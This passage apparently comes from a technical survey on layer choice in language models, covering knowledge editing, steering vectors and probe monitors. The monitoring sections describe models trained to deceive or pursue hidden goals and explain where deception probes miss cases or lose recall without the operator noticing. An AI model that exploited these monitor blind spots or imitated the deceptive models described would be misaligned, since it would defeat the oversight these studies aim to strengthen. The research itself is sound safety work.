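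A fairer test uses outcomes that vary more. Hase and colleagues also measured whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their old answers. They tried other editing tasks too, including fact forcing, which trains the model to give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject. This makes the task as similar as possible to causal tracing. The layer leaves some of the variance in these outcomes unexplained, and the last column below, calculated from their results, is the share of that remainder that tracing explains.

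| Task and method | Outcome | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, ROME | Rewrite score | 94.7% | 94.8% | about 2% |
| New answer, ROME | Paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% | 3% |
| New answer, ROME | Similar subjects | 1.1% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning one layer | Rewrite score | 69.7% | 72.4% | 9% |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers | Rewrite score | 63.4% | 66.6% | 9% |

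The objection is therefore right about the headline figure, but the main finding still holds. For paraphrases, plenty of variance was left to explain, and tracing explained almost none of it. Even the little that tracing explains may not help an editor, because negative relations also add to the variance explained in these regressions. When Hase and colleagues combined the three measures of success, facts with larger tracing effects were often slightly harder to edit at that layer.

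Tracing helped somewhat only with fact forcing, and even there Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. They got similar results with a second model, a second dataset, a wider tracing window, and a test that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. The pattern also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, the choice of edit layer explained 92.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

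One remaining explanation is that a single trace is too unreliable to predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The trace peaked at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for a sentence beginning "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". If an eight-layer shift like this is common, we can learn little about the fact itself from a trace of one wording, regardless of how storage relates to editing.

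Hase and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information that the model gathers at others. On this view, tracing and editing test different things, so an edit's success or failure neither confirms nor refutes a trace.

### Later evidence on where edits work

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the overriding idea on attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to find 16 of a model's 1,024 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and made the model more truthful by adding a direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads. But the probes and the directions came from the same data, so the method may have produced poor directions for the other heads.

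They therefore trained the best possible change for each set of heads, and random sets then often did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five worked as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on location, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. So a successful intervention at one place is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

Each fact may still have its own best layer that tracing fails to find. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for that layer directly by editing every fact at every layer, using a refined version of ROME on three models. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

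The fixed layer came close in most cases. On three datasets of short facts, choosing each fact's layer with hindsight improved accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any of the models. The gap was larger on WikiBio, which has longer entries:

| Accuracy on WikiBio | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Fixed layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
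| Gemma3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

Even these gaps overstate what an editor could gain, because nobody would know each fact's best layer in advance. The comparison also measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. The best layer for making the edit carry over to paraphrases, or for leaving other facts unchanged, might vary more between facts.

The choice of layer still matters. On another dataset, random layers in GPT-2 XL gave an accuracy of 85%, compared with 99% for a layer that Datta and colleagues selected using the model's gradients. But which layers worked well depended mostly on the model and much less on the dataset, and a tenth of the facts was usually enough to find a good one. Here the user needs a population result, because a layer that works for most facts in a model is worth knowing even if it isn't where any particular fact is stored.

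Averaged tracing can sometimes help find a layer where edits work well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the averaged tracing effects and the success of edits rose and fell together across layers (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers beyond the tracing peak. One would have to run the edits to know whether tracing predicts their success in a given model.

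*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) directly compared choosing edit layers for each input with choosing them by causal tracing, in Gemma3 with images as well as text. Choosing per input raised the success rate of edits from 95.2% to 96.0%, but success on rephrased inputs fell from 93.3% to 91.1%. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give little reason to prefer a separate layer for each input.

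### Measuring the effect of a steering vector

The most common way to build a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. A researcher collects questions with a desired and an undesired answer, and records the model's state after each answer. The vector $v$ for a layer is the average difference between the two. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the state at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

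Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how well this works on single inputs with a score called steerability. For each question, they steered with seven values of $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the model's preference

$$m(\alpha) = \log P(\text{desired answer}) - \log P(\text{undesired answer}).$$

Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven points. If $m$ is −1 without steering and rises by 0.75 each time $\alpha$ rises by 0.5, the steerability is 1.5. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the preference is 1.25, and the model has switched to the desired answer. If $m$ had started at −10, the same slope would have left it at −7.75, and the model would not have switched. A high score therefore means that the vector moves the model's preference toward the desired answer, but the answer may stay the same. A negative score means that the vector moves the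 preference away from the desired answer.

### Choosing a layer for each input

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of 1,000 two-option questions about traits and attitudes, such as narcissism, openness, and willingness to accept a new goal. For each trait, they found the fixed layer with the highest average steerability. They then found the best layer for each question and trained a small network to predict it from the question's text.

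| | Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of an input's best layer from the fixed layer | 3.8 layers | 6.5 layers |
| Gain in steerability with the layer chosen in hindsight | 55% | 86% |
| Mean steerability, fixed layer | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Mean steerability, predicted layer | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Gain with the predicted layer | 19% | 12% |

The predictor achieved roughly a third of the hindsight gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. One reason is that it had only 400 training questions per trait to learn from and had to choose among about 24 layers in Llama or 35 in Qwen, some of which were best for only one question. On two other datasets, with free-text answers, it picked the best layer about 40% to 45% of the time.

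The hindsight figure is also too high a target, because the best of many measurements is partly luck. A layer may be best for a question only because of the question's exact wording or layout, which a predictor can't learn from other questions. A result from Gadgil and colleagues fits this explanation. They relabeled the training data, giving each question whichever of its two or three best layers was most often the best for other questions. The predictor became more accurate, and steering with it improved further.

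Missing the best layer often does little harm. On average, each question's second-best and third-best layers also gave higher steerability than the fixed layer. This again partly reflects choosing layers in hindsight, but it helps explain how a predictor that is often wrong can still be useful.

#### Inputs that move the wrong way

At the fixed layer, 24.6% of questions in Llama lacked positive steerability, meaning they did not respond or moved the wrong way. Using the predicted layers reduced this share to 15.4%. In Qwen, it fell only from 16.7% to 14.6%.

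Gadgil and colleagues constructed a miniature model with four possible inputs to show how this can happen. Here is how much steering changes the desired behaviour in it:

| Input | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | +5 |
| Third | +2 | −1 |
| Fourth | −1 | +5 |
| Average | +0.5 | +2 |

Layer 2 is the best fixed layer, but it makes the behaviour worse on half the inputs. Choosing the best layer for each input would give an average of +3.5. The best layer varies because the model sets negative numbers to zero between the two layers. This removes part of the effect of steering at layer 1 for the first and third inputs, but not for the other two. The effect of the same vector therefore depends on the state it is added to.

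In the real models, the average for a whole trait was occasionally negative. Gadgil and colleagues mention two cases in Qwen, both on changed prompts: narcissism when the system message encouraged the desired behaviour, and openness when the user's message discouraged it. Using the predicted layers made both averages positive. On safety questions with free-text answers, steering Llama at the fixed layer gave a mean steerability of −0.045, which is too close to zero to count as a push in the wrong direction. Using the predicted layers raised it to 0.857.

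#### Changed prompts

The changed prompts also test whether the predictor generalizes beyond the exact strings in its training data. Gadgil and colleagues trained it on the plain questions, then added a sentence for or against the trait, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology", to either the system message or the user's message. With the standard vector, steering at the predicted layers worked better than steering at the fixed one in all eight comparisons. The smallest gain was from 1.028 to 1.172 and the largest from 1.140 to 1.674, both in Llama.

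This is good evidence that some of the variation between inputs is predictable and persists when the context changes. The added sentence left the question itself unchanged, so the result doesn't show that each question has one best layer regardless of its wording.

#### Fitting the direction instead

An input may seem to need its own layer because the vector suits it badly at the fixed one. Gadgil and colleagues also tested a method called L2S, in which a small network produces a different vector for each input. Here is the mean steerability with either the vector or the layer adapted to the input, and with both:

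| Model | Neither | Layer only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 2.098 | 2.363 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 1.888 | 2.071 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.229 | 0.985 | 0.873 | 0.982 |

In the two older models, adapting the vector helped more than adapting the layer. In Qwen3-32B, either change gave most of the improvement, and doing both was no better than adapting the layer alone. Choosing a layer may therefore help partly because it finds one where a shared vector happens to fit the input, in which case the best steering layer may depend as much on the vector as on the input.

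### One layer for each concept

Most steering methods choose one or a few layers for a whole concept. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied single-vector steering for 20 concepts in three models. The best layer and strength varied by concept, so a layer that suits one concept can make another seem impossible to steer.

To narrow the search, Robertson and colleagues ran many questions with and without the concept and computed the difference between each pair of runs. They ranked the layers by how closely these differences agreed in direction at the end of the prompt. When they searched only the 15 highest-ranked layers, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best result. The final result hardly changed on average, but it was clearly worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of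 100 in the worst case.

They also measured how much the direction of a concept varies between questions, which they call granularity:

$$\text{granularity} = \frac{\text{average similarity of differences within a question}}{\text{average similarity over all pairs of differences}}.$$

If differences within a question have an average similarity of 0.6, but the average over all pairs is 0.3, the granularity is 2. The concept has a fairly clear direction for each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower final scores (a correlation of −0.46). Choosing a better layer can't fully solve this, because no single vector points the right way for every question.

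*TopoSteer*, a method by Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), chooses one set of layers per concept without trial steering. It treats the same kind of differences as points and favors layers where they are widely spread, measured by the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with an earlier selector that favors layers where the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart and the differences point in the same direction. *TopoSteer* did better in 10 of 15 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one.

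The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. When steering Qwen-3B towards conscientiousness, the earlier selector chose layers 21 to 23, and the model gave the desired answer an average probability of 52%. A variant of *TopoSteer* that ignores the lengths of the differences chose layers 33 to 35, and the average probability was 85%. So a per-input method can look good only because it is compared with a poorly chosen fixed layer.

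*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), by Nelwan and Wicaksono, makes the stronger case for choosing layers per input. The best set of layers, identified in hindsight, varied between inputs, and for most combinations of trait and model, no fixed set worked as well as choosing per input. Some fixed rules made the model worse than it was without steering. Nelwan and Wicaksono built a method that predicts several layers to steer for each prompt without knowing the right answer.

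Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with *TopoSteer* on six traits. The average probability of the desired answer was 81.25% with layers chosen per input and 78.90% with the standard version of *TopoSteer*, which took about half the time. However, the variant that ignores lengths averages 81.50% over the same models and numbers of layers:

| Model | Layers chosen per input | *TopoSteer*, standard | *TopoSteer*, ignoring lengths |
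|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama-8B | 85.8% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen-3B | 68.6% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 89.0% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Choosing the layer for each input beats this variant by 0.9 to 3.5 points in four of the five models, but loses by almost 8 points in Qwen-3B. So the best layer does vary between inputs, but one well-chosen layer for the whole concept can work as well as choosing one for each input.

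### Why the best layer to change may not be the settling layer

An intervention changes the answer only if its effect reaches the output, and later layers can weaken or undo that effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers steered at layer 9, an early layer where probes were close to their most accurate, but the model's behaviour didn't change. When they traced the effect of steering at a single layer, they found that the next few layers undid it. Steering at a range of layers made the effect last until the output.

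The direction matters as well as the layer, because a probe learns whatever separates its examples, including features that later layers hardly use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Steering with these probes worked much better, especially in early and middle layers, and they detected the concept almost as well. Even when a model relies on a direction, steering along it may not correct the model's errors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a direction that probes had found in a medical model lowered its performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model did rely on it, but adding a fixed vector did not correct its errors.

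Steering can also work at layers well before any answer is readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added a vector for the task "name the capital of this country" at layer 4 of a Llama model, which then answered with 88% accuracy. The logit lens placed the right word among its top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts. Probably the vector specified the task and later layers found the answer. Across 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked without a readable answer in ten, and the reverse happened in only three.

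A change made in a late layer is less likely to be undone, because little computation remains after it. Rana's moves between centroids, for example, corrected more answers when made after the onset layer than when made at that layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, for 24 pairs of opposed concepts, steering worked only in late layers, where the output layer could already decode the concept. This conflicts with the results for the capitals task, but the two kinds of vector do different jobs. A vector that favours particular words has to match the representation the model uses to output those words, while one that sets a task needs later layers to carry it out.

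For many concepts, the best layer seems to lie between these extremes. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered 14 models towards using analogies. Steering worked best near the layer where the concept's direction stopped changing, before the model had settled on particular words. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar order in a model that handles text, images and sound. Steering worked best at layer 19, probe accuracy levelled off at layer 20, and the model settled on its words at layer 23. The study suggests that steering needs both a readable concept and enough remaining layers to amplify the vector's effect. A rule based on this idea failed badly on another model, predicting layer 10 when steering worked best at layer 19. *From Geometry to Behavior* therefore tried every layer on 100 test prompts to choose where to steer.

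## Choosing the layer for a monitor

A monitor only has to read something about the model's answer, such as whether it is false or deceptive, whereas a steering vector has to change the answer. A probe that runs alongside the model is one kind of monitor that needs little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses such probes to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini. Developers usually choose a probe's layer by the average score it gives over a dataset. If the model settles its answer to some prompts after that layer, the probe may miss those cases.

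### Building a probe monitor

To build a probe for false answers, a developer collects answers labelled true or false, runs the model on each one, and saves the state after every layer, usually at the last token. For each layer $\ell$, the developer then fits a set of weights $w_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that turn the state $h_\ell$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_\ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}}.$$

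The developer compares the layers on new examples, keeps the best one, and sets a threshold for raising an alarm, such as the score that only 1% of true answers exceed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), even a probe that reads every layer takes several orders of magnitude less compute than a small separate classifier.

The usual metric for comparing layers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair wrongly gets 0. Rana's figures for recognising near misses are also AUROCs.

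### What a good average can hide

AUROC averages over all the false answers, so a large group that is easy to detect can hide a small one that isn't. If 90% of false answers score above every true answer, and the other 10% score no differently from true answers, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Even if that 10% scored below every true answer, the AUROC would still be 0.90.

AUROC also doesn't show a monitor's recall, the share of cases it catches at its threshold. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions had 97.7%. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the difference in recall could be much larger. For the agent Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the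 steps after the side task began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

Recall also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a probe at layer 16 catches 95% of the cases that settle before that layer. It also catches 30% of those that settle after it, perhaps because it has learned that certain topics often lead to false answers. A second probe, at layer 28, catches 80% of both kinds.

| Share of cases that settle late | Recall at layer 16 | Recall at layer 28 |
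|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 80% |
| 23% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 80% |

A developer whose test data contain 10% late cases would choose layer 16. If half the cases in deployment settle late, the monitor's recall falls to 62.5%, and layer 28 would have been the better choice. The false-alarm rate depends only on the harmless cases, so it may not change, and the operator may not notice the fall in recall.

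Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. With free-tier users, it was meant to behave like the original model. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. An equal mix would give a recall of 48%, far from the rate for either group. However, the free-tier denials may not be misses. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, in which case those denials aren't lies.

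### Differences between datasets

Several studies have looked for the best layer on different datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes to detect wrong answers from three sizes of the model Qwen3. For each dataset, they report the median depth of the best layer over the three sizes, as a share of the network:

| When the probe reads the state | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) | MedQA (medicine) |
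|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| After the answer | 68% | 69% | 89% |

In a 36-layer model, the median depths of 58% and 83% correspond to layers 21 and 30. But each median comes from only three values, and one of the MedQA values is close to arbitrary because the smallest model's linear probe was barely above chance even at its best layer, with an AUROC of 0.514.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a smaller difference in the best layer between datasets. It tested three models on three datasets of factual and hallucinated (made-up) answers. The best layer was 12, 13 or 14 in Llama, 14 or 16 in Mistral, and 18 on every dataset in Qwen. All three datasets use ready-made answers, which may be why they differ less than general knowledge, maths and medicine.

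A poor choice of layer can make a monitor much less effective. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, compared rules for choosing a layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over five sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.603 with the worst rule and 0.725 with the best, which they developed themselves. Their rule estimates how many independent ways the states vary at each layer and chooses the first clear peak, without using labels. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation error also scored 0.725 on these questions. On summaries, their rule did better than this method, averaging 0.608 against 0.591 in Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 in Mistral.

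On other tasks, the layer hardly matters. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) trained probes at 11 layers of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell flattering replies from neutral and critical ones. Accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.3% from layer 5 to layer 29. When accuracy varies this little, chance can determine which layer scores best. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, resampled the data for probes that detect instructed lies. For the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, the median best layer was 6, with a 95% interval from 1 to 32. A probe at layer 33 still had an AUROC of 0.998, so the data can't show that any one layer is best.

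### Differences between kinds of case

Within one dataset, different kinds of statement can become readable at different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 for simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", but became accurate only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting the cities in a list.

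The probes' early success on simple facts also did not extend to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues tested the same probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked true negated statements below false ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who tested only on statements without "not" could choose layer 4 and get a monitor that is systematically wrong about negated ones.

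*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that conflicts over which tool to use were easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers, while conflicts over the names of a tool's arguments were generally easiest to detect in later layers than that.

For deception probes, the wording of the training instructions matters more than the layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training reply is a factual statement preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained 2.7%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 71.0% and 5.8%. However, they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, so the 2.7% doesn't show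 that an early layer would have worked as well.

They then fixed the layer at 20 and compared probes on ten datasets. A probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on validation data, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Using a different probe for each dataset, matched to a type of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard probe.

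The larger figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each matched probe by its score on the dataset they were testing. When they chose the probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types. Matching probably helps, but by less than 0.108. Every probe read the same layer, so none of this gain came from the choice of layer.

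Kumar tested more directly whether the wrong layer explains such failures. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset where the model contradicted its own beliefs. Across the pairs of datasets, switching to the best layer for the new dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.028 on average. The two kinds of deception seem to have different directions in the residual stream, so a probe for one fails on the other at any layer.

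### Differences between single prompts

The comparisons so far are between datasets or kinds of cases. They don't show whether each prompt has its own best layer, because every AUROC averages over many prompts. Probes at two layers may have the same AUROC but miss different cases. If each probe catches 90 of 100 lies, together they may catch anywhere from 90 to 100, depending on how many misses they share.

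A developer can check whether late settling causes the misses by running every layer's probe on each missed case. If the probes catch the case from some later layer onward, the chosen layer was too early for that prompt. If no probe catches it, changing the layer won't help, and the training data probably lack similar examples. The developer should run this check on cases that weren't used to choose the layer, and on harmless cases too, since some layer's probe may flag almost any prompt by chance.

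### Combining several layers

Reading several layers avoids having to choose one. Lee and colleagues scored every layer on the training data, kept the five best, and averaged their probes' predictions. Here are the average results over their three models and three datasets:

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
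| Five best layers, averaged | 0.954 |

Combining five layers reduced the share of pairs that the monitor ranked wrongly to 4.6%, only slightly below the 4.8% for the best single layer. The improvement over the middle layer was larger, at 1.3 percentage points, so combining layers mainly helps when the developer doesn't know which layer is best.

These results support a broader argument that simple probes are enough. Lee and colleagues computed the difference between the average states for hallucinated and factual answers. When they removed this one direction, the AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance. Neither a small neural network nor any of the more complicated methods they tried beat a linear probe. This is strong evidence for ready-made pairs of answers, but it may not extend to answers that a model writes itself. In a small test on 817 such answers, the same direction gave an AUROC of only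 0.477. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found that neural networks were better than linear probes at flagging individual words in long texts, but the advantage was small at a fixed rate of false alarms. On one dataset, recall at 10% false alarms rose from 68.9% to 70.2%.

Why does combining layers add so little? Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a useful formula in *HalluTracer*. If the score differences between false and true answers are normally distributed,

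$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the average scores for false and true answers, $\sigma$ is the typical spread within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging layers that are equally good leaves $d$ the same but reduces $\sigma$, because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose five layers each have an AUROC of 0.90. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the average has an AUROC of 0.95. If the correlation is 0.9, which is more realistic for neighbouring layers, it reaches only 0.91.

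Guo and colleagues found that averaging all layers worked better than using one layer chosen on the training data. Learning a separate weight for each layer raised the AUROC by at most another 0.72 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that the average did worse than the best single layer, but they chose that layer with hindsight, which makes it harder to beat.

Averaging probe scores over layers can miss cases where the model settles its answer in a late layer. If probes at five layers give a case scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.48, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would miss it. Raising an alarm whenever any layer's score exceeds the threshold would catch it, but if each probe has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 5%.

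A more flexible probe can learn how to combine the layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs that all used the same six layers. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, averaged linear probes reached 0.89, while a small transformer that reads layers and tokens together reached 0.98. But the transformer read many tokens and the linear probes read only one, so the improvement may not come from how the transformer combined the layers.

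### When one late layer is enough

If information stays in the residual stream once it appears, a single probe near the final layer can detect it whether it appeared early or late. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports this pattern for a model's coming answer of "True" or "False". Probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in a Gemma 2 model, and later layers kept the information. However, a monitor is more useful if it detects something the output won't show, such as whether the answer is a lie, and this may no longer be clear in a late layer.

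*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a Llama-3.1-8B model that, during reinforcement learning, answered allies truthfully but deceived rivals. At some points in training, the score of a truth readout at the last layer fell to 0, while scores in the middle layers stayed between 0.86 and 1. A score of 0 means that a monitor using that readout would have been consistently wrong. The expertise signal that Okamoto and Sarti studied also faded well before the last layer. To detect signals like these, a developer needs to monitor a middle layer or several layers.

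A monitor that must act before the model answers can still use a late layer, because the model runs all its layers before it produces the first token. But the probe can read only the prompt, and the prompt's last token may not contain enough information. Waiting for the first token of the answer has limited benefit. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used the state at that token to predict whether answers to general-knowledge questions would be right. Accuracy was 75.9% for Llama 3 8B and 78.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 69.9% and 56.7%, so the probe added much less for Llama. Probes on written reasoning can run later and use more of the text.

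A monitor that has to change the model's state before the current token is finished must read from a layer no later than the one it changes. If the correction takes place at layer 20, the probe can't use activations from layer 25. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* therefore uses the earliest layer where the probe's accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of the best.
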